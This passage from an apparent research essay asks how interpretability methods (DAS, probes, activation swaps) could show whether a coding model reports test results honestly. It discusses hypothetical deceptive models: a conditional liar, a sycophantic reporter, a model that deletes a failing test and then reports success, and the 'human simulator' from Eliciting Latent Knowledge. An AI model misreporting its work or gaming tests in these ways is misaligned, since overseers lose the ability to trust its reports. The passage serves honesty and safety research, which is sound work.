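Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find the rotation that revealed the circuit in their trained same/different network. The network had three layers. Each object was a random vector, so the final test could use objects the network had never seen, and the network answered every question correctly.

They tested the circuit against two other hypotheses that also solve the task on paper. In one, the only intermediate variable is whether the first pair matches. In the other, it is the identity of the first object, with all the comparing left to the last step. They also tried to do without rotation, by searching through runs of neighbouring neurons and by rounding the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of single neurons. The best scores in the first hidden layer were:

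| Intermediate variables | DAS | Search over neurons | Rounded rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight rotated directions for each comparison. With one direction for each, the score was still 0.88. Each score is the best of three runs, and the paper labels them as results on training data, although its appendix also lists 19,200 test pairs. Overfitting is probably not a serious problem, since a 16-by-16 matrix has only 256 entries and DAS trained it on 640,000 pairs. A fairer criticism is that the search over unrotated neurons covered only neighbouring ones, so 0.60 is not the best they could do.

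As a control, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks. In small networks, it couldn't raise IIA above chance. It began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough random network contains, for almost any behavior, some direction that produces it.

They also checked whether a successful direction that seemed to mean "the first pair matches" instead held the objects themselves, with the comparison happening later. They trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first comparison to look for the first object's identity. This rotation scored 0.51, about chance, so the network had computed the comparison by then.

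A language model gave a different result. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that scored 1.00 when tested as the relation between the two words. But a second rotation inside that subspace recovered the identity of a word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace was closer to a record of the two words than to a judgment about how they relate. A coding model could have the same problem. Directions that behave like "the test passed" under every swap might hold only the last few words of the log.

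### Price comparisons in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) next studied a model that nobody had trained for the task. They chose Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to answer yes only if the amount fell inside the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

They used a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, and compared four hypotheses about how Alpaca might decide whether an amount falls within a range. One was that it checks whether the amount is above the lower bound. Suppose the base input is \$3.50 with a range of \$1.30 to \$8.55, for which the answer is "yes", and the source input is \$2.00 with a range of \$4.00 to \$8.00, so the amount is below the lower bound. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activations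 that encode this result from the source run into the base run should change the answer to "no", even though \$3.50 is inside the base's range.

| Hypothesis | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Checks both bounds | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Computes the midpoint of the range and the distance from it | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Treats the range as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

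The random rotations make the gap wider than it first looks. Checking the bounds beats its baseline by 0.36 to 0.40, and the two rival hypotheses beat theirs by only 0.10 to 0.12. (The two successful hypotheses don't conflict, since a model that checks both bounds also checks the lower one.)

These are the best scores over seven layers, many positions in the text and three training runs, so some could be luck. The transfer tests are better evidence. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on the range \$5.49 to \$8.49 and applied it unchanged to \$2.51 to \$5.51, where it scored 0.95. The score for both bounds stayed at 0.83 when they put irrelevant text in front of the prompt, and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". On an untrained network with the same architecture, DAS reached 69% at some positions, about the same as always giving the most common answer. It could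 also find directions that pushed the network towards the words "dog" and "give". But the score from the untrained network fell to 0% in every transfer test. In a large model, a high IIA on one narrow set of prompts is therefore weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger if the score holds on new prompts.

Both experiments are now dated. Alpaca was a small model even when it was new, and its task consists of two comparisons. A coding model that reports on its own work is much harder to test, because the right answer for every swap is harder to work out.

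### A swap that creates its own effect

The sharpest criticism came later in the same year. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can succeed by switching on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x$$

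The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$, but nothing reads it. The unit $h_2$ would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is always 0.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the base activations to (3, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. IIA counts this as a complete success because the network behaves as if its input were 5, yet $h_3$ still holds 1. The output changed because the swap carried the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, into $h_2$, which does.

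A test for honesty could give a wrong result in a similar way. Suppose one direction in a coding model's activations tracks the length of the error log but no later layer uses it, and another could change the report but stays constant in normal use. Swapping activations along the sum of the two directions would change the report exactly as $R = B$ predicts, even though the report doesn't depend on that summed direction in normal use.

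Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, which can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model does this partly by using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a single direction for that signal in each of two places. One was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The other was the MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons that the earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

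The first figure in each cell is how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would eliminate the preference on average, and a larger one would reverse it. The second figure is how often the model's answer flipped.

| Overwritten activations | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that DAS found | 46.7%; 4.2% | 140.7%; 74.8% |
| The same without its unread part | 13.5%; 0.2% | 127.5%; 63.1% |
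| Everything at that location | −8%; 0.0% | 123.6%; 54.8% |

At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions destroyed most of the effect, and replacing the entire MLP activation made the model slightly *more* confident in the correct name. If the MLP carried the signal, swapping all of it should work at least roughly as well as swapping one direction. In the residual stream, where "unread" means unread by the three components known to use the signal, the effect survived both checks. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS can find faithful directions, but that a successful swap isn't enough to show that it has. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is hard to explain as something the model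 had learned.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Several of the researchers behind DAS replied within a couple of months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reran the name experiment and got nearly the same numbers, an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but interpreted them differently. GPT-2 gets more than 90% of these sentences right, so they take the 4% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP, and they argue that an analyst who looked at IIA would never have claimed otherwise.

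Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that one component rarely decides an answer alone, so a shift in the model's confidence matters even if the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues object that such a measure can mislead, because lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. That is true, but the shift in the experiment was much larger. GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% brings that down to roughly 6 to 1.

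The reply makes a stronger case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The answer often did flip in this experiment, and the effect vanished when they removed the unread part of the direction. But they had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction supports only the trivial hypothesis "return the source's answer", and probably wouldn't work for any other fact. So neither experiment shows a direction that has a high IIA on new examples because of an unread part.

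Wu and colleagues also criticize the check itself, because it appears to reject the one direction that is obviously right. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal in the three-unit network. But part of the $h_3$ direction is also unread, since $h_3$ can be raised and $h_2$ lowered so that the output stays the same. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

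This argument depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction by a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remaining vector to that length changes the activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, so $h_3$ passes the check. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but here it removes the loss. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled check, because the remaining vector points the same way in both cases. The check therefore can't separate the two in a network with a single output. The check has more output dimensions to use in GPT-2, where an MLP writes to 768.

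The deeper disagreement is about whether "illusion" is the right word. The same three units can also be described by the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$, their difference, and the third unit. The output is then $x - x + x$, where each term is a copy of the input and the first two cancel. A swap along the sum changes one real copy and leaves the other two alone. Wu and colleagues see this as a fact about how the network represents its input, which a good method should be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is arbitrary in the toy network. But they doubt that real models contain so many cancelling copies, because reading their results this way would imply them in nearly every MLP between two components that pass a signal.

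The concern remains for claims about honesty, whichever word one prefers. In an unedited run, the two copies cancel, so the output would be the same if neither existed. An analyst who cites a swap as evidence that a report depends on an internal state should therefore also show that swapping the whole location works, as it did in the residual stream.

### Combinations the network never produces

As in the three-unit example, swapping activations can put a network into a state that no input produces. This didn't happen in the hand-built same/different network because its two pairs vary independently, but the parts of a trained network are rarely so independent. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives $(r, r)$, which is about 1.4 times as far from the origin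 as the edge is. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates must eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes. They also measured departures with three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task. Their coauthor Christopher Potts also coauthored the DAS paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

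Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the earlier results are wrong. Some departures are harmless, for instance if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive and the swap changes only its size. Others can mislead the experimenter. In one of their examples, an edit to a small network produces the expected answer through a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. In an extension of this example, the same edit gives the expected answer in one context and an unrelated answer in another, so an experimenter who tried only the first context would miss the problem. There is no general method for distinguishing harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction depends on what the analyst is claiming.

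Grant and colleagues' partial remedy is to train DAS not only to produce the predicted answer but also to keep the swapped activations close to the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the high-level variables. On the Alpaca price task, giving this second goal a small weight brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, training on the second goal alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting rotations worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues stress that smaller departures from natural activations reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't rule them out.

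The remedy is hard to apply to the test that matters most for honesty, which distinguishes $R = B$ from $R = T$. That test requires setting the belief variable to "failed" while the log still records a pass. If the network always reads its logs correctly, this combination never occurs naturally, so there are no activations to average. Averaging over all runs with failed tests doesn't help, because those activations also carry traces of the failing log. Unless the experimenter has inputs on which the network gets the result wrong, such as garbled or misleading logs, the swap has to put the network in a state it has never been in.

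## What it takes for a network to represent a proposition

A successful swap shows that some activations behave as the variable $B$ should, but not that they represent the proposition "the test passed" rather than, say, "the user thinks the test passed". Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what gives an internal state its content, and some now apply their answers to neural networks.

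### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and describes an experiment for each. Activations represent a property of the input if

1. they carry information about the property,
2. the system uses that information to perform its task, and
3. they could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

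She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

The experiment for the first condition is a probe. Write $H(Z)$ for the uncertainty about a property $Z$ and $H(Z \mid h)$ for the uncertainty that remains once the activations $h$ are known. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a good deal of information about $Z$. But carrying information is a weak criterion for representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the activations of language models such as BERT contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If carrying information were enough, a test log would represent the test's result at least as well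 as any network that reads the log.

For the second condition, Harding considers what happens when an experimenter removes only the information about the property. The experimenter edits the activations until every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties keep making the same predictions. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it was using information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but this isn't evidence that the model was using the removed information.

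The third experiment corrects a state instead of erasing it. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to "grammatical". The same experiment would help diagnose a coding model that reports a pass after a failed test. If changing the state from "passed" to "failed" also corrects the report, the original report was probably a mistake. If the state was already "failed", the problem lies somewhere between the state and the report.

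Whether a state represents something correctly depends on more than the information it carries. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields think about representation, compares a person with normal vision to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The second person reaches left for an object on the right, and it's natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But both people's visual states carry the same information, because flipping an image loses none. Likewise, a probe would do equally well on a network whose "passed" and "failed" states were reversed, so something besides correlation has to determine which state means "passed".

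### Content from causal role

In a paper on computational explanation, Geiger, Harding and colleagues suggest that what a state represents depends on its role in the system. They return to the circuit for the same/different task and suppose that $A_3$ and $A_4$ represent two facial expressions. $B_2$ then correlates perfectly with whether the expressions match, and the circuit needs it to get the right answer. $B_2$ can also be wrong. If someone sets it to 0 when both faces are smiling, the circuit gives the wrong answer. So $B_2$ meets all three criteria, and it represents sameness because of its role in the circuit. When the circuit is a causal abstraction of a network, the activations that map to $B_2$ inherit this content.

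This asks more of a state than Harding's use experiment does, as the hand-built network for the task shows. A probe can read the first comparison from the unit $k_3$, whose value is 0 or 1. Setting $k_3$ to 0.5 makes the probe's prediction 50–50 and leaves the other hidden units alone. The output becomes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.495 - 0.99\,q),$$

which gives the wrong answer only when the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so the network does seem to use the information in $k_3$. But $k_3$ doesn't play the role of $B_1$, as the earlier swaps showed. Harding can reply that the output didn't get worse in the expected way, since a network that had lost all information about the first pair should be right only half the time. A high-level model settles what "expected" means before the experiment starts.

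The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already mean something. The circuit's wiring doesn't make $A_3$ stand for a face, and if $A_3$ and $A_4$ stood for two switches, $B_2$ would represent whether the switches were in the same position. In the coding example, the analyst has to decide whether $T$ stands for "the test passed" or "the log records a pass", and $B$ inherits whichever meaning the analyst chose. When a log is misleading, one of these can be true and the other false, and the user cares whether the test passed. Harding mostly avoids this problem by stipulating the task and discussing properties of text. She notes that to represent the wider world, a state would need something beyond its role inside the model, such as a causal connection to the things it represents.

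Error is also harder to find in a trained network than in a circuit. Suppose a network's state matches the test result except on very long logs, where it is always "passed". A high-level model with the rule "$B = 1$ if the test passed or the log is very long" fits the network perfectly, and in that model $B$ is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, a network like this implements that model. To say instead that the state misrepresents long logs, as seems natural, an analyst needs a reason to prefer the simpler but less accurate rule "$B = 1$ if the test passed". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the odd cases as errors and tend to correct them.

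### Does a representation have to be able to fail?

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman does not include misrepresentation among these conditions.

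Yetman objects that Harding's third criterion ties accurate representation too closely to success. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they hold it the wrong way round, while someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine if they stay on the highways.

A deceptive model resembles the first driver. Such a model might answer "passed" exactly when its internal state represents a failure, so its reports are always false even though the state is always accurate. If an experimenter erased the information, the model would have to guess and would be right about half the time, so its reports would become more accurate. With truthful reporting as the task, Harding's experiment would therefore fail to show that the model uses the information. Harding could reply that truthful reporting isn't this model's task, but then the analyst needs to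 know what the model is doing before choosing the experiment. Yetman's conditions handle this case more easily because they require a change in behaviour rather than a loss of performance.

Still, an account of honesty must allow for error, because the difference between a mistake and a lie depends on whether the internal state was right. Yetman's examples show that inaccurate representations don't always cause failure, but not that accuracy is irrelevant. The second driver's map is still wrong about the side streets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) take a third position in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They argue that the criterion is redundant for representations of truth, because any state that marks claims as true or false could mark one incorrectly. This seems right for a belief variable, as long as something has already settled which value means "true".

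Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to one task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, and a state that represents the test result should help explain both what a coding model reports to the user and whether it goes back to fix the code.

### Information that goes unused

A state can carry information that the network never uses, like $D_1$ in the second circuit for the same/different task. Baker and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. The signal leaving the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs much more processing. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format, although texture doesn't help the rat find food. A state can also be relevant and easy to read but have no effect on behaviour. Baker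 and colleagues think that looser and stricter concepts of representation suit different research projects. A claim of honesty requires the strictest concept, because a report can't depend on a state that has no effect.

Yetman discusses Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. When they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, so it can't simply have memorised games. Other researchers trained linear probes to read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they added a vector that flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents propositions about the board, although a network may use a state on some inputs and not on others.

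However, the choice of proposition mattered. Earlier probes had looked for "black", "white" and "empty", and only the non-linear probes succeeded. Late in the game, the network often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. A probe could still read the board state from the network, but the move wouldn't depend on that representation. Similarly, a coding model might use its record of the test result when a user asks a detailed question, but ignore it when writing a routine summary.

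### Standards for belief

Representing a square on a board is different from having something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that internally tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to help determine the output. They propose four requirements that a network can meet to varying degrees.

The first is accuracy. The tags should mostly be right on questions the model should be able to answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Similarly, when we interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we start by assuming that they have true beliefs about obvious things, like whether it is raining. Checking accuracy also requires questions with settled answers, so "Humans have free will" can't be in the test set, even though people would like to know whether a model represents it as true.

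Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with each other. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its tag. The tags should also cover combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". An analyst can check coherence without knowing the right answers, so the check is useful for contested questions.

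Uniformity requires the same method of reading the tags to work across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the benefit of people studying the network. A network that tracked truth differently in every domain might have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe trained on one domain to find out what it believed in another.

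Their last requirement is use, which covers much more than answering questions about what is true. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the belief. But nobody can predict the effect of changing a belief without knowing what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave very differently.

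Yetman regards these as conditions on one type of representation and finds "a role appropriate for belief" too vague. A high-level causal model can make that phrase more precise by specifying which variables $B$ affects and how. But a model with a single $B$ for a single test can't supply coherence or uniformity, because those require a model that covers many propositions.

### True, widely believed or likely to be asserted

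Even an accurate tag may be tracking something other than truth. Consider four statements:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Likely to appear in text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of Italy | Yes | Yes | No |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could learn any of the three properties. Negations help separate truth from what is likely to appear in text, and popular misconceptions help separate truth from what people believe.

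Herrmann and Levinstein had already shown that this problem is real in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, using datasets without negations. Herrmann and Levinstein repeated the experiment on a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. As Yetman reports, the probes scored between 72.2% and 97.3% on the original six datasets, but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases worse than chance. On a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

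A probe could do worse than chance on negated statements if it learned something other than truth. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The product $ts$ is then 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and $-1$ otherwise. On plain statements $t$ and $ts$ are identical, so a probe trained on them can learn either. On negated statements they are opposites, so a probe that learned $ts$ would get every one wrong, and a probe that learned a mixture could score near 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still failed after some training on other negated sentences, which should have taught them to distinguish $t$ from $ts$.

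Coherence alone doesn't solve the problem either. In 2022, Burns and coworkers proposed a method that searches for coherent tags without using labels, but it also proved fragile when sentences contained negations. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many properties are coherent. One of their examples, "believed by most Westerners", would pass many of the same checks as "true".

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) went further by intervening. One of their methods takes the average activations for true statements, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for false ones, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and uses the difference as a candidate truth direction:

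$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

They then asked a model whether a statement was true or false and shifted the model's activations along the direction while it processed the statement. These shifts could make the model treat false statements as true, and vice versa.

This experiment is evidence of use, but the statements were simple, uncontroversial facts, so a direction for "widely believed" could have produced the same results. The model was also asked only to judge whether statements were true, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction guides other behaviour, as in the umbrella example. Marks and Tegmark also found that the best direction can differ between closely related groups of statements, such as plain and negated claims about cities. One hypothesis they consider is that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single truth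 feature. Herrmann and Levinstein treat such differences as weak evidence against uniformity, though they think better methods might find a more complicated pattern that works across domains.

Yetman is less worried about rival properties, because a state that most directly tracks a correlate of truth still carries information about truth, much as cells in the visual cortex carry information about objects by responding to patterns of light on the retina. This is a fair defence of probes in general, but it is less reassuring for honesty, where the important cases are those in which truth and its correlate differ. For example, a coding model might have a direction for "a summary would normally describe this as a success", which would usually match the truth but fail in the cases where a user needs it. Harding adds that when two properties are correlated in the training data, there may be no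 fact about which of them the network represents.

### Beliefs that belong to someone else

To follow a story, a model needs to track what the characters believe, including their false beliefs. The activations that do this carry information, affect the model's answers and can be wrong. They may therefore meet all of Harding's criteria, even though they represent the characters' beliefs rather than the model's own.

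In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions on Llama-3-70B-Instruct to study how the model tracks characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds.

In the causal model that Prakash and colleagues propose, the network labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story, and stores the matching labels together. When asked about a character and a container, it finds the matching drink label, such as "second drink", and then uses that label in a later step to look up the drink itself. Swaps between stories support this division into two steps. At middle layers, a swap changed the answer to the other drink in the base story, as expected if it changed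 the label from "first drink" to "second drink". At later layers, a swap changed the answer to a drink from the source story.

So the state that steers the answer at middle layers acts like a pointer to "beer" or "coffee" and doesn't contain either word. A coding model might store the test result the same way, as a pointer to a line in the log that it looks up only when it needs to answer. A probe trained to read "failed" could then find nothing at a location that the report depends on.

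In the coding example, suppose the user writes, "I think the test passed, but can you confirm?" The network may now have one state for the test result and another for what the user thinks. If the user is right in all of the experimenter's examples, the two states always agree, and DAS could find either one. A sycophantic model may base its report on the second state, in which case swapping that state would still change the report as $R = B$ predicts. The experimenter needs some conversations in which the log records a failure and the user expects a pass, and others in which it's the other way round.

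Even then, a network may track what the user, a document's author and a fictional character each believe, without any further state for what the network itself takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to this possibility, and think it wouldn't be very useful to describe such a network as having beliefs.

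## What it takes to report a proposition faithfully

Suppose a coding model has an internal state for whether the test passed, separate from any state for what the user thinks. Whether the model reports faithfully then depends on how that state affects what it says. People judge honesty partly by whether an answer changes when the speaker has something to gain, and partly by whether the speaker acts on what they say. The rule $R = B$ includes neither, so the high-level model needs more variables.

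### Six variables and four conditions

Each variable is 0 or 1:

- $E$, the evidence, is 1 if the test log and the rest of the input point to a pass.
- $B$, the belief variable, is 1 if the network takes the test to have passed.
- $Q$, the question, is 0 for "Did the test pass?" and 1 for "Did the test fail?"
- $I$, the incentive, is 1 if something in the situation favours the answer "passed", such as a hopeful user or a reward for finished work.
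- $R$, the report variable, is 1 if the answer says that the test passed. A "no" to "Did the test fail?" therefore counts as $R = 1$.
- $A$, the action, is 1 if the model moves on to its next task and 0 if it goes back to repair the code.

In an honest model, $B = E$, $R = B$ and $A = B$. This high-level model is an illustration that combines published criteria for representation, belief and introspection. It isn't an established definition of honesty.

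A network that fits it meets four conditions. Subscripts show which variables an intervention has set, so $R_{B \leftarrow b}$ is the model's report after someone sets $B$ to $b$.

1. **Content.** $B$ represents $X$, the proposition that the test passed.
2. **Dependence.** Without an incentive, the report follows $B$ whatever the evidence and the question: $R_{B \leftarrow b,\, I \leftarrow 0} = b$.
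3. **Incentive independence.** Adding an incentive while $B$ stays fixed leaves the report unchanged: $R_{B \leftarrow b,\, I \leftarrow 1} = R_{B \leftarrow b,\, I \leftarrow 0}$.
4. **Shared use.** The same $B$ guides actions other than the report: $A_{B \leftarrow b,\, R \leftarrow r} = b$ for either value of $r$.

We have to check dependence on both questions to detect an intervention that only makes the model more inclined to say "no". When asked whether the test passed, the model will switch from "yes" to "no", as $B \leftarrow 0$ predicts. But when asked whether the test failed, it will still say "no", whereas $B \leftarrow 0$ predicts "yes".

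The test of incentives has to hold $B$ fixed because an incentive can also be evidence. A user who writes "it should pass now, I fixed the bug" is hoping for a pass and has also given the model evidence that it will pass. Anthropic's experiment with the word "cheating" varied something like $I$ but didn't hold the models' internal states fixed, so the label may have changed what the models represented as true, not just whether they disclosed it.

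Testing for shared use is also complicated, because a language model reads its own output. Once it has written "the test failed", it may repair the code because of that sentence. To rule this out, the experimenter can insert the same report into the model's output in both runs, or observe the model's behavior before anyone asks for a report.

The rule $A = B$ is also too strict for real models. A lazy model might correctly report that the test failed and move on anyway, which is a fault but not dishonesty. Shared use should therefore require only that $B$ guides some other actions, in ways that make sense given the model's goals.

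### Five models and what they fail

| Case | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | $R = B$ and $A = B$, but $B$ is wrong this time | Passes all four |
| Conditional liar | $R = B$ if $I = 0$; $R = 1 - B$ if $I = 1$ | Fails incentive independence |
| Evaluator's view | $R = H$, where $H$ is what the evaluator would believe | Fails dependence |
| Recomputed answer | $R = E$ | Fails dependence |
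| Separate states | $R = B_1$ and $A = B_2$ | Fails shared use if $B$ is $B_1$; fails dependence if $B$ is $B_2$ |

A sincere error meets the conditions as long as $B$ is usually right, so that it makes sense to call this occasion an error. But some honest mistakes fail a condition. If Mythos 5's "verified end-to-end" message came from a state that meant only "every check so far came back clean", the content condition fails for the proposition the user cared about, even though the message was sincere. A report that fails a condition isn't a reliable guide to $X$ through $B$, but the model didn't necessarily lie.

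The conditional liar behaves exactly like an honest model when $I = 0$, even under interventions on $B$, so an experimenter who swaps activations only between neutral conversations can't tell the two apart. When $I = 1$, $B$ still fully determines the liar's report, but the liar reports the opposite of what $B$ represents.

To illustrate the evaluator's view, suppose the coding model deleted the failing test, so the log now shows only passes. A reviewer who reads the log would believe all is well, so $H = 1$. If the network has kept track of what it did, $B = 0$. The model reports $H$, and overwriting $B$ does not change the report. However, an analyst who searches for directions that control the report will find $H$ and may well label it $B$. With that labelling, the model passes dependence and incentive independence. It fails content, because $H$ represents what a reviewer would think,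 and it will probably also fail shared use, since a reviewer's mistaken belief is of little use for producing working code.

The recomputed answer is hard to call dishonest, because it comes straight from the evidence and is right whenever the evidence is. But it has to pass through some activations, and an analyst could choose those activations as $B$. The model would then pass the dependence test. If its actions use the same activations, the original $B$ was the wrong choice; otherwise, this is the model with separate states.

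Dependence alone is too easy to satisfy, because every report depends on some internal state. Shared use also requires the model to use that state for something other than the report. A model that uses one state for the report and a separate one for its other computations fails this test whichever state the analyst picks, even if the two states agree on every input tested.

### Direct translators and human simulators

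The evaluator's view has a well-known precursor in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. Humans then train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. They worry that a thief could take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine. The humans would then never know about the theft, even though the predictor may have modelled it in detail.

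Two reporters fit the training data. The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a human would believe after watching the footage and reports that. They give the same answers on every example that humans can label correctly, but differ when the footage is misleading, which is when people most need the answer. Christiano and coauthors couldn't rule out that the human simulator is easier to learn, since the predictor's representation of the world may be hard to translate into human concepts.

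The direct translator has $R = B$ and the human simulator has $R = H$. An intervention that changes $B$ but not $H$ can distinguish them, even without examples where humans are wrong about the answer. But finding the activations for $B$ requires examples with known values of $B$, including some that a human evaluator would get wrong, because otherwise $B$ can't be distinguished from $H$. The experimenters can create such examples by tampering with the camera themselves, since they will know about the tampering and an ordinary evaluator won't.

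Christiano and coauthors were interested in the worst case, where this isn't enough. A reporter could simulate the best-informed person involved, who in a staged case is the experimenter. Its answers would then be right in every staged case but wrong in a real theft. Swaps make this failure easier to catch than answers alone do, because the experimenter can also check whether the state behind the report guides the system's actions. But swaps still can't supply labels for facts that no human knows.

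### Deception without looking inside

Another approach defines deception entirely by behaviour, using structural causal games. These are causal models in which some variables are decisions and each agent chooses a decision rule that maximises its expected payoff. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines belief, intention and deception for these games. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and applies them to two small games.

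An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition if three things hold:

- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision.
- $T$ has a false belief about the proposition.
- $S$ does not believe the proposition.

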